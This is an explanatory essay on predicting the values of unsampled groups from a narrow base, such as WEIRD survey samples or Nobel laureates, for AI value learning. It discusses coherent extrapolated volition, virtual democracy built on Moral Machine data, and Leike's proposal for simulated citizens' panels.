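# Predicting the values of unsampled groups from a narrower base

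## What it means to predict the values of people who were not asked

People who try to learn human values, whether to guide an AI system or to write a law, can rarely ask everyone the result will affect. They ask some people and infer what the others want. This inference is most doubtful when the people asked come mainly from one culture and the others don't. Judging it requires some knowledge of survey statistics, cross-cultural psychology and ethics.

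Suppose a company asks a thousand adults in one country how its AI system should respond to a family dispute. A 24-year-old woman has a job offer in a distant city, but her parents want her to stay and help look after her grandmother, and she asks the system what to do. Respondents answer on a scale from 1 (the system should urge her to follow her parents' wishes) to 5 (it should urge her to decide for herself), and most choose 4 or 5. The company trains the system accordingly and releases it worldwide. A woman in a farming district on another continent, where three generations live and farm together, now gets advice that nobody in her district helped shape.

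The thousand respondents are the *sample*, the people from whom the company collected data. The *target population* is everyone whose values the company wants to know, which for a system released worldwide means more or less everyone. The farming district is an *absent group*, a part of the target population with no members, or almost no members, in the sample. The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose values are the input to the whole process, and the story so far leaves it open. The company might say that it wanted the values of its own country's adults, or that it wanted to act on the values of all eight billion people and used the thousand as evidence about them. The data would be the same either way, but if the company meant everyone, the base includes the district even though no interviewer went there.

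Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction with different terms. "Standing" concerns whose views count, "measurement" concerns how to identify those views, and "aggregation" concerns how to combine them. People can have standing even if nobody has measured their views.

If the company surveys Americans, its sample is also WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan introduced the acronym in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) to describe the societies that supply most of psychology's research subjects. These societies hold about 12 per cent of the world's population, according to a figure from Henrich and his colleagues that is repeated in *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* gives their share of the samples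 in psychology and the behavioural sciences as 70 to 90 per cent. Many of those participants are American undergraduates, so a sample can misrepresent its own country even before it is used to predict the values of another.

### Projection and idealisation

"Working out what people want" can refer to two different inferences. *Projection* is predicting the present values of a group that was not asked, using data about other people. *Idealisation* is working out what someone would want if they knew more, thought more and understood themselves better.

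Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an everyday example of idealisation. A friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and the host brings lemonade because the friend would want it if the friend knew what was in the refrigerator. The host starts from a model of this particular friend and changes one belief. If the guest is instead a stranger who hasn't said a word, and the host brings lemonade because the last ten visitors liked it, the host is projecting, which means guessing the guest's wishes from other people's rather than improving on the guest's own.

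Predicting a distant group's values may require both inferences. The clearest illustration is an example that the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) uses in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to explain idealisation. Fred is choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, because he wanted the diamond and chose A only because he guessed wrong. He calls what Fred wants in this sense Fred's "volition". The step from the request to the volition is so short here that most people would skip it and say that Fred wants B.

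Yudkowsky then makes the example harder by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer from the fictional "Islets of Langerhans", where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asking what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need many facts, several whole disciplines, new skills, and views on moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. A crash course would take years. Different possible Freds would come out of it and write different AIs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Some of Fred's wishes still carry over. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

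Yudkowsky's account of idealising Fred's wishes assumes detailed knowledge of Fred, at best a complete readout of his brain and otherwise an approximate model of his mind. A team that has never visited the island and has only the answers of a thousand Americans does not know what Fred wants now. It has to predict his present wishes about kin, property or the dead from the Americans' answers, and then idealise those predicted wishes. Any error in the prediction carries over into the idealisation, because on Yudkowsky's account an extrapolation has to begin from the person's current self and rely on that person's judgment of what counts as "wiser". If the prediction is wrong, the team ends up with the considered opinion of someone who doesn't exist. The error would do no harm if enough reflection brought people to the same views from any starting point, but that is a further claim and needs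 its own evidence.

One reader asked Yudkowsky whether he planned to treat human volitions as a data set and extend its trends outward. He replied that he meant a detailed model of each individual mind, good enough to approximate what would happen if the person were given new knowledge, thought for a year, or had fifty more years to grow up. Elsewhere in the same document he accepts much less detail. He writes that he wants to extrapolate the volition of a population, and that the result might be 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition. He also speculates that very crude models of present-day individuals, built from a tiny amount of information, might get some aspects right. The cruder the model of each person, the more it must rely on projection from what is known about other people.

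Projection also removes a safeguard. Yudkowsky says that in ordinary life, a helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the disagreement is final. When a team infers a person's wishes from someone else's answers, that person never hears the argument and so has no chance to reject it.

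### Coherent extrapolated volition and the choice of base

Fred belongs to a larger proposal called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's suggestion for what a superintelligent AI should do. Its input is the wishes of everyone now alive. The idealising step works out what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. The AI then acts only where the idealised wishes agree. In Arbital's illustration, nearly everyone might want, on reflection, not to end up as paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping, so the AI would prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a mild, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear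 preference of 10 per cent. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though in the same text Yudkowsky was already having second thoughts about building these rules in from the start.

Neither the idealising step nor the agreement rule determines whose wishes are included. Discussing CEV in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this set of people the "extrapolation base" and counted it among the proposal's free parameters, which can be set differently to produce different versions of CEV. Choosing "everybody" still leaves open whether to include people with severe dementia, the dead, the unborn, animals and digital minds. One option Bostrom describes is to start with the adults alive when the AI is created and use the first extrapolation to decide whether to include others. Leaving someone out of the base doesn't mean ignoring them, since the people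 in it may wish them well. But the interests of those in the base may weigh more, and if the AI acts only on broad agreement, ungenerous members could block protection for everyone outside it.

Arbital defines the base as all living people and explicitly includes uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. So Fred is in the base, but no survey will sample him.

Baum argues that the AI could not settle by itself who takes part, because whoever sets up the process has already decided who takes part in any later decision on that question. He gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

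Recent writing on AI alignment keeps parts of CEV and drops others. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes holding AI to human aspirations, follows CEV in replacing the preferences revealed by people's behaviour with an idealised target, but objects that CEV requires solving the entire extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint. Both objections concern idealisation. A developer could accept them fully and still need projection, because even respecting only what people want today requires guessing the present wishes of those who were not asked.

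### The average, the spread and the verdict after reflection

The company might want to predict the farming district's average answer, the spread of its answers, or the conclusion its people would reach after reflection. For any given question, each of these is harder to predict correctly than the one before.

The average is a single number, the district's mean answer on the scale from 1 to 5. Errors about individuals cancel out as long as they aren't mostly in the same direction. The prediction can also be checked with a small survey. If answers in the district have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, the mean of a random sample of four hundred residents will usually be within 0.14 points of the true mean.

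By the spread I mean something that a correct average can hide: how far the residents differ among themselves.

Suppose half the district's adults are over forty and half are under. The older half splits evenly between answers of 1 and 3, and the younger half between 3 and 5. A model that knows only people's ages, and gets each age group's mean right, predicts 2 for every older resident and 4 for every younger one. Its average for the district is 3, which is correct. But a quarter of the residents answer 1 and another quarter answer 5, and the model predicts neither answer for anyone.

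The general rule behind this is the law of total variance. Write Y for a person's answer and X for the traits the model knows, here age group:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The left side is the total variance of the answers, which is 2 in the district. The first term on the right is the variance between the age groups' means, and the second is the average variance within an age group; each is 1. Predictions that give each person their group's mean include only the first term, so they omit half the variance. A modeller can restore it by adding random variation to each prediction, but must then know how much people of the same age differ *in the district*, and the only data on that come from elsewhere.

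The loss matters for any rule that gives weight to strong feeling. Under CEV a firm objection from a tenth of the population might outweigh a lukewarm majority, and the age model has no firm objectors to report. (Yudkowsky uses "spread" for something else, the uncertainty about what a person would turn out to want. Here it always means differences among people.)

Predicting the verdict after reflection requires both projection and idealisation, and how hard it is depends on how far the reflection goes, which Yudkowsky measures by "distance". At short distance, people would readily agree with the result once somebody explained it. For example, if residents answered 1 because they assumed that the grandmother had no other carer, but an aunt lives next door, an interviewer could find their corrected answer by mentioning the aunt. At medium distance, the result would seem obvious only in retrospect,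 after long education and argument. At long distance, the present person would find it incomprehensible. No survey can find that result, and a definite one may not exist. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should not force an answer.

Some reflective verdicts are still easy to predict. Bostrom points out that idealised humanity would more plausibly wish for future people to live rich and happy lives than for everyone to sit on stools in a dark room in pain, and we can say so without a superintelligence. Fred's view of the paperclips is similar, and is probably safer to predict than the district's average answer about the daughter and the job. Prediction is harder on questions where informed and decent people in different places might still disagree, and the family dispute looks like one of them.

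Writers have proposed three ways of dealing with absent groups. One is to learn values from a small, chosen group and treat that as enough. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this approach for CEV. Another is to question a sample of people and model the rest. The most demanding is to include everyone.

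## The case for learning values from a small, chosen group

The fullest defence of a narrow base is *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, which someone writing as Phlebas posted on LessWrong in 2011. Phlebas accepts nearly all of Yudkowsky's proposal but would start from a few distinguished people, the living Nobel laureates in the sciences, instead of everyone.

"Initial dynamic" is Yudkowsky's term for the process the AI runs first. The AI uses it to work out what process people would want instead, then switches to that one. So Phlebas isn't proposing that laureates steer the world permanently. On reflection, they might want to include everyone else, and Phlebas thinks this may well happen.

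A single person would be an even simpler starting point, but that person might be a psychopath. The risk shrinks as the group grows, and Phlebas thinks it becomes tolerable long before the group includes everyone. The post then compares a base of laureates with a base of all humanity on six criteria: how obvious, practical and safe the choice is, how good the resulting values are, how clear a signal they give, and how fair the arrangement is.

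### What a small base makes easier

Phlebas calls a choice obvious if people would arrive at it separately, without discussing it. Phlebas considers all of humanity the most obvious base. If the base has to be smaller, laureates come to mind quickly, so picking them looks less arbitrary than picking the AI's own programmers. One commenter doubted that obviousness had any value here, and imagined aliens isolating every person and asking each to name humanity's moral spokesman, with everyone trying to guess the winning answer. The commenter expected many votes for the Pope and the Dalai Lama, and concluded that an obvious choice may be a poor one.

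A stronger argument is that scanning a small group is more practical. As Phlebas understands CEV, the programmers must give the AI detailed recordings of human brains before they switch it on. Learning to scan one brain doesn't make it affordable to scan seven billion, and some people will refuse. The first attempt may also fail, because Yudkowsky wants the AI to shut down if it finds nothing coherent. Failing with laureates would waste money and their time, but failing after a worldwide scanning campaign would mean every society on Earth had been disrupted for nothing, and few people would agree to a second attempt.

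A commenter replied that a lottery would solve most of this. Random people are no harder to scan than laureates, and they come from everywhere. If the programmers drew a thousand people at random, a group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity would have about ten members in the sample, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of having none. Phlebas answered that somebody would still have to count everyone, including uncontacted tribes, and get the winners to comply. Phlebas suggested that a lottery open to anyone who applied might avoid both problems, or that the programmers could mix lottery winners with laureates. But people who apply may differ from people who don't, and word of the lottery might never reach the farming district. Even so, practicality is only a reason to scan few people, and a lottery can keep the number small about as well as a Nobel committee can.

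The argument from a clear signal does favour people who resemble one another. An AI will struggle to get any answer from contradictory or unpredictable wishes, and Phlebas expects fewer of both in a group with similar aims and ideas. In the comments, Phlebas adds that programmers could study a small number of minds in great detail, look for particular problems and run trials, none of which they could do with seven billion. The post therefore suggests that a careful extrapolation of a few people might come closer to what humanity as a whole would want than a botched extrapolation of everybody.

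One critic thought this underestimated the AI, since a competent AI could discover that a subset was a useful shortcut. Phlebas replied that the programmers supply the AI's definitions, including what it means for a person to "know more" or to grow up together with others. If those definitions are poor, a superintelligence will follow them faithfully and compute a poor answer.

Leaving execution aside, the claim resembles a familiar trade-off in statistics. Suppose the programmers want the average answer of all humanity to the question about the daughter and the job, and they estimate it from *n* people drawn from some group. The expected squared error is

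error = bias² + variance / n

where the bias is the gap between the group's true average and humanity's, and the variance measures how much members of the group differ among themselves. A homogeneous group has a small variance. Say laureates' answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and humanity's have one of 1.4. If the laureates' average is only 0.1 points off, a hundred laureates give an error of about 0.014, which beats the 0.020 from a hundred people drawn at random. If the laureates' average is a full point off, their error is just over 1, and *two* people drawn at random do slightly better. These figures are invented, but the laureates' own answers could never show which case holds, because the answers would look equally tidy in both.

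CEV faces a further difficulty because the AI is supposed to leave a matter alone when people disagree about it. If humanity was evenly divided over whether the daughter should decide for herself, but nearly all the laureates thought she should, the AI would find agreement and might act on it, because the programmers had left out the people who would have objected.

### Whether distinguished people have better values

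Phlebas's argument from safety starts with a worry that Yudkowsky himself raises, that perhaps only 20 per cent of people are kind, or would become kind if they thought for longer. The other 80 per cent might approve a rule that lets anyone do anything with their own computing power, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, because they would lose nothing by it. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility. Phlebas thinks laureates are a safer choice, because a life devoted to science takes a certain quality of character, but admits that such a small group might fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

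The commenters were not persuaded that scientists are kinder. One wrote that laureates differ from other people mostly in being clever, and that CEV is already based on what people would want if they were cleverer. Choosing laureates therefore selects for intelligence, which the idealising step would give everyone anyway. The quality that matters is moral character, and a physics prize is weak evidence of that. Another commenter expected trouble from a group with such similar backgrounds and ideologies and "unusually large egos". Phlebas conceded that the laureates are not especially virtuous and replied that the average person is even less so, but offered no evidence about how either treats other people.

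If the worry about unkind majorities is sound, it supports selecting people for kindness. One fallback Yudkowsky mentions, in case extrapolating everyone's values turns out badly, is to start from an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people in the "99% niceness bracket". That would select for kindness while keeping some of the variety among people.

Phlebas also hopes that laureates would give better values, judged by what the post calls "aesthetic standards". Yudkowsky expects hatreds to cancel out and affections to add up when the AI combines everyone's wishes. Indians and Pakistanis may dislike each other, but the things that both want would survive. Phlebas fears that what survives may be crude. Finer values that laureates share, such as delight in the world as it really is, could be lost when everyone's wishes are combined, and humanity might choose a future of endless empty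 pleasure. Phlebas calls the values common to humanity "relatively primitive" and contrasts the laureates with an "IQ-80 tribesman". Phlebas grants that this man might reach exactly the same values as the laureates if he had knowledge and time to think, but would start with laureates in case he didn't.

A defender could argue that leaving people out seems safe either way. If reflection leads everyone to the same values, their absence changes nothing, and if it doesn't, their worse values can't spoil the result. But the second case assumes that the tribesman and the laureates still disagree after reflection, so the laureates' verdict doesn't predict what he wants, even though the future they choose may be better by Phlebas's standards. The post combines two different claims, that the laureates are a sample from which to learn what humanity wants and that they should be the base because their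 values are superior. Evidence for one claim tends to count against the other, since the more exceptional the laureates are, the less anyone can learn from them about other people.

Phlebas gives fairness little weight, arguing that being left out counts for almost nothing compared with the happiness and suffering of everyone who will ever live, and that the laureates would only set the starting point. Yudkowsky argues that programmers should follow whatever rule they would want their enemies to follow, but this doesn't persuade Phlebas, who would rather al-Qaeda's programmers used all of humanity but is happy to trust a personal judgment that laureates are a better choice.

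One commenter raised the practical objection that extrapolating one's favourite group is like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Whether it benefits a team depends on how many other teams are building such an AI and how they would respond. Phlebas accepted that this counted in favour of including everyone, if rival projects were likely. The commenter then listed five organisations already working towards human-level AI.

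### The psychological unity of humankind

A small group can represent humanity only if people are fundamentally alike. Anthropologists call this idea the "psychic unity of mankind". Lancaster University's *Psychic unity of mankind*, a short reference entry, traces the idea's place in anthropology to Adolf Bastian, the nineteenth-century founder of German anthropology. According to the entry, anthropologists still generally accept the idea but no longer build much theory on it.

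The modern argument for learning values from a small, chosen group comes from evolutionary biology. In *On Universality and Uniqueness*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides ask how there can be one human nature when every person has a unique combination of genes. They answer that evolution produces both the shared design and the individual variation. Yudkowsky gave a popular version of the argument in his 2008 essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*.

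His argument concerns complex adaptations, traits such as eyes or emotions that need many genes working together. Suppose gene B helps its carriers only if they also have gene A. If A is rare, most carriers of B get no benefit from it. If B gives an advantage *s* when A is present, and a share *p* of the population has A, then B's average advantage is *p* × *s*, so natural selection hardly favours B until A is common. Once B is common too, a third gene that depends on both can spread, and a complex adaptation builds up in this way, one nearly universal gene at a time.

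Yudkowsky illustrates this with an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried independently by a tenth of the population. Only one person in a million has all six. Someone with one of the genes has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of having the other five, so each gene gives its carriers on average a hundred-thousandth of the full benefit, which is far too little for selection to spread it. By the time a species has a working adaptation of this kind, practically every member has it. Birds all have wings, for example, though some have smoother feathers than others.

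The brain is full of complex adaptations, so the same should hold for minds. Yudkowsky points to emotions such as joy, fear and disgust, which he says appear in every known culture with the same facial expressions, and to the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of things found in every society, including jokes, promises and marriage. The one exception he allows is that men and women may differ in their emotional makeup where selection has pushed the sexes in opposite directions. So even on this theory, a base drawn mostly from one sex would need checking.

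The argument has gaps. A commenter noted that if a fifth of the population carries gene A, selection for gene B is five times weaker but may still be strong enough for B to spread. In *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending also dispute part of the claim that human minds have changed little since our ancestors left their original environment. But Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) reports that even they accept there has probably been too little time for new complex adaptations, so the claim that humans share their basic mental machinery looks fairly safe.

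The principle doesn't cover everything that prediction from a narrow base requires. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of pity, which nearly everyone can feel, but in amounts that vary enormously between people and situations. Knowing that the capacity is universal doesn't tell us how much pity someone will feel. Someone else asked whether ideas were as uniform as genes. The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was that the principle doesn't apply to ideas, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. A custom doesn't have to spread through the whole species before another custom can build on it.

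Psychological unity gives good reason to think that the woman in the farming district loves her parents, minds being ordered about, and would feel guilty about leaving her grandmother. A Nobel laureate in the same position would recognise all of these feelings. But the company's question is about how much weight each feeling should get against the others, and people learn what a daughter owes her family. The shared psychology is compatible with an answer of 1 and with an answer of 5. The argument from genes can't establish how far cultures differ on such questions, but surveys can measure it.

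Shared desires don't guarantee agreement either. Two brothers may quarrel because they both want the family farm. One of Yudkowsky's readers applied this point to CEV, arguing that if people everywhere want to promote their own ends, there may be few things they all want.

### Predicting other people and caring about them

The laureates might serve absent groups even if their own values were quite different, because they could care about the people in those groups and want them to have what those people want for themselves. One commenter under Phlebas's post wrote, "Through me, my dog is included." The owner cares about the dog without sharing its tastes. Phlebas similarly argues that programmers would do better under a base of a thousand kind strangers than under one made up of themselves and 999 psychopaths.

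Even Yudkowsky's version of CEV relies on the people in the base to care about everyone outside it. The Arbital article leaves out other mammals because, if people ought to care about animals, their idealised selves will see this and protect them. It leaves out the dead for the same reason. The article acknowledges that this reasoning alone would also justify a base of only the AI project's contributors, who could care about the rest of humanity in the same way. The case for including living people in the base therefore needs separate arguments, about fairness and about avoiding a fight for control.

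Concern is a different route from prediction, and in one respect an easier one, because it requires only a general wish that other people's lives go as those people want. A laureate can have that wish without having the right opinion about the daughter and the job, and idealised laureates may well have it.

But a kind person still has to find out what others want. A chemistry laureate might care deeply about the woman in the farming district without ever having met anyone like her. The chemist could ask her, but then the woman would join the sample, and the process would no longer rely on laureates alone. The chemist could instead imagine what she herself would want in the woman's place, but that is projection again, with the same uncertainty as before. The dog owner seems to avoid this problem only because the dog lives in the same house and shows what it wants every day.

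Under CEV, the idealised chemist would know whatever the AI knows, so she could act on the woman's real wishes if the AI had studied the district closely. The process would then combine a narrow base with very broad information, which is probably the best form Phlebas's proposal can take. Phlebas expects a superintelligent AI to find ways of learning about human brains with little disruption. But if the AI had data only on the laureates and people like them, its account of the district would itself be a projection, and the chemist's kindness couldn't make it more accurate.

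Even a well-informed person can care about someone's welfare without caring about their wishes. If the chemist left home at eighteen and has been grateful for it ever since, she may sincerely believe that the young woman with the job offer would be better off leaving, and the more she cares, the harder she may push. Arbital's arguments against giving animals a vote allow that people can be right to care about animals' welfare and still be horrified by what the animals would choose. A laureate could feel the same way about people in the farming district.

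People outside the base also depend on others to use influence on their behalf. Under Arbital's scheme, someone who wants animals protected may have to use up some bargaining power to get it, leaving less for other aims. A commenter on Phlebas's post hoped that if enough people valued what others wanted, the ties between them would include all of humanity, though a biologist who spent every day with chimpanzees might be disappointed on the chimpanzees' behalf. Those ties start from everyone's relatives and neighbours if the base is all of humanity, but from a small circle if the base is a group of laureates, and the farming district would then mostly have to rely on the goodwill of strangers.

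Phlebas would answer that the laureates could always vote to let everyone in. If they did so at once, the narrow start would have saved some trouble in building the AI, but the work of learning what billions of other people want would remain. If they voted against it, the woman in the district would have to live with their decision, even though she might never have been asked anything.

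## The case for sampling some people and modelling the rest

Even a kind decision-maker can't help someone without knowing what she wants. Some proposals try to work this out without asking her. Developers question some people, build a model of how people choose, and use its predictions wherever they have no answers. If the model of the population is good enough, they don't need to consult any particular person, or perhaps any particular group.

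### Predicting a population without knowing each person

Yudkowsky's account of CEV allows for this approach. Readers often asked him whether an AI could model people accurately without running simulations detailed enough to be people themselves. He replied that avoiding such simulations might limit how well the AI could predict an individual, but that it might still predict some wishes of humanity as a whole much more reliably. He gave the hypothetical example of 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something.

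Ordinary polling shows why a population can be easier to predict than a person. Suppose 80 per cent of humanity agrees with some proposition. Anyone who guesses "agrees" for each person will be wrong about one person in five. But the share who agree in a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

so about 2,650 people are enough to estimate humanity's share to within two points, with 99 per cent confidence. The number would be much the same for a single large city.

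This fails when the sample is biased, as it was with the laureates. Suppose pollsters miss a fifth of humanity, and 40 per cent of those people agree, compared with 80 per cent of everyone else. The poll will show about 80 per cent agreement when the true share is 72 per cent, and questioning more of the others won't correct the error.

Yudkowsky's figures also concern what people would want after idealisation, which no pollster can observe. He intends them for a limited purpose, which he calls "emergency first aid" for civilisation until people can vote directly. The AI would look for measures that were good enough across the range of things humanity might want, and he guesses that people's wishes are more likely to converge the more obvious the need is. Very coarse models might be enough for that. He would enjoy knowing that his own choices had counted, but doubts that CEV needs this to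 work. He also worries that a ban on lifelike simulations could bias the results systematically. This gives little support for using a coarse model to settle the family dispute, where the need is far from obvious.

### Virtual democracy

Computer scientists have built systems that do something similar with people's present preferences. In this approach, called virtual democracy, a system learns a model of each person's preferences and feeds the predicted preferences into a voting rule (*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, 2023). In an early example, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built a system that chooses whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes have failed and someone is bound to die (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017).

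First, each participant sees two ways the accident could end and picks one. The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, which record how many men, girls, female doctors, dogs and so on are involved, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

The system then fits a separate model to each participant's choices. The model consists of a list of weights, β, one for each of the 23 numbers. The value a person places on outcome *x* is the weighted sum β · x plus some random noise, and the probability that this person prefers *x* to *z* is

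P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a difference in value into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

Suppose one participant's weights are 0.5 for each adult spared and 1 for each child. Three adults are then worth 1.5 and one child is worth 1, and the difference of 0.5 gives a 69 per cent chance that she would save the adults. The system can use these weights to predict her vote on any accident it can describe with the same 23 numbers, even one she has never seen.

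The last step is to combine the votes. A car can't poll 1.3 million models in the instant before a crash, so Noothigattu and colleagues average everyone's weights in advance, and the car picks the outcome that scores highest under the averaged model. They prove that the choice of voting rule then hardly matters, because any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will select that outcome as a winner.

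Averaging can change the result. Suppose two voters each value saving the adults 1 point more than saving the child, and a third values saving the child 3 points more. The average favours the child by a third of a point, although the model gives each of the first two voters an 84 per cent chance of voting for the adults. Such reversals were rare in the real data. Over 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated election among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten.

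Those percentages compare one model with a large collection of other models. They don't measure how often the modelled voters agreed with the real ones, which Noothigattu and colleagues say they couldn't test because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together. There is some reason to doubt the models, since the system had to estimate 23 weights for each participant from only about 14 choices, and many different sets of weights will fit so few choices equally well. In a simulation where each voter had 20 weights, models fitted to 30 choices per voter found the right winner 74.6 per cent of the time, and models fitted to 100 choices per voter found it 88.2 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise about individuals to cancel out when they combined the models, which is reasonable for errors that point in different directions.

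Later researchers dealt with the shortage of data in two ways. Kim and colleagues assumed that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, which let them use millions of other people's choices to help estimate each person's weights, and their predictions improved. Lee and colleagues asked fewer people more questions. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food, and their voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. The Pittsburgh system is the more convincing model of its voters because the researchers questioned nearly every kind of person with a stake in the decision.

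### Who played the Moral Machine

The choices about accidents came from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that it gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They relied on the site going viral. Visitors could see which characters they had spared most often after a session of 13 dilemmas, compare themselves with other players and share the results with friends.

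The participants were 2.3 million internet users who chose to visit the site, according to *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018), a form that accompanies the article. About 586,000 supplied usable demographic details, and only 27 per cent of those were female. The site was in English alone for its first months and then added nine languages, but not Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably resembles the connected, tech-savvy people who would buy driverless cars first, and they tell policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. They also point out that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries for such a complicated experiment would have been close to impossible.

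The main preferences were strong. Worldwide, people preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. Awad and colleagues then took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, measured nine such preferences in each, and grouped the countries whose profiles were most alike. Three clusters emerged:

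| Cluster | Countries | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | A stronger preference for humans over pets than in the Southern cluster |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | A much weaker preference for saving the young and people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | A stronger preference for saving the young, people of high status, women and the fit; a much weaker one for humans over pets |

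The clusters matter for predicting an unsampled country's preferences because personal details were little help. Awad and colleagues tested age, education, gender, income, politics and religion and found that none had a sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences. A model given only these details about people in Pakistan would therefore predict something close to the worldwide average and miss whatever distinguishes the Eastern cluster.

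Facts about whole countries were more useful. People in individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group, and people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The more a country differed from the United States in its answers to the World Values Survey, the more its Moral Machine answers tended to differ, with a correlation of 0.49. A modeller could use relationships like these to estimate the preferences of a country with no respondents. The estimate would probably beat the American average, but with a correlation of 0.49 it could still be far off. The modeller would also have to assume that a pattern found among people who visited the site holds in places where hardly anyone did.

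Researchers still use the Moral Machine data to test voting methods, often with countries in place of individuals. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* uses countries because 13 comparisons per person produce inaccurate individual models, and it cautions that its results don't justify automating moral reasoning. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses 137 countries as voters. It excludes any country with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios, and any whose model predicts less than half of the country's choices correctly. These rules are sensible for an experiment because they keep out bad models, but in a real decision they would leave thinly sampled countries unrepresented. The farming district could go unrepresented even if its country were included, since a single national model mostly reflects the people who used the website.

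Collecting more answers wouldn't fix every problem with the data. *Life and death decisions* argues that the dilemmas assume unequal treatment, so they can't easily show whether people want equality. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender must still save either the men or the women, and the system then fits a weight to her choice.

### Simulated citizens' panels

A list of 23 weights can't represent an argument, or a person who changes her mind after hearing one. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested using language models to represent both. He published it on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, with a subtitle that presents it as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

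The proposal starts from deliberative democracy, in which a small "mini-public" of randomly chosen citizens studies a question, discusses it and reaches a decision. Leike thinks people should always take part in important decisions. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an AI system faces millions of small questions about values, such as whether to refuse a particular joke. He wants a cheap approximation for these small questions.

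The developers would first collect questions that are hard for a chatbot because they involve value judgments. They would then hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record everything. Each participant would also write a one- or two-page description of the experiences and convictions that shape their views. Leike prefers this to a list of demographic traits because people with the same traits often disagree. The developers would then train a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's description. For a new question, they would run many copies of the model with different descriptions, let the copies debate, and combine their conclusions by compromise or vote.

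Leike imagines a button beside each of ChatGPT's answers that would let a user object. Pressing it would start a debate among a simulated panel on whether the answer was appropriate, which the user could read or join. If the panel sided with the user, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the system's training.

He considers several ways to check the imitations. Participants could rate how well the model represents them, or the developers could compare a simulated panel's decision with that of a real panel on the same question. He thinks the comparison comes closest to testing what matters, but it is also the most expensive, because it requires the real panel that the simulation was meant to replace. The developers could also rerun a debate with different simulated members to see how much the decision depends on who takes part, but the simulated panels could all reach the same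 decision and still misrepresent the people they imitate.

Leike's simulated panels are meant to represent what people value now. When people's moral views change, he would record new deliberations and train the model again. Full CEV would instead require the simulated people to develop their views over time, and he warns that making them better informed and more critical tends to change their values.

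Leike cites *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind, as a first step in this direction. They trained a model to draft statements that small groups could agree on, using British political questions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* discusses a 2024 successor by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues. Both systems help actual participants with different views find common ground, so they need much less prediction than a panel with no people in it.

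### New questions and new people

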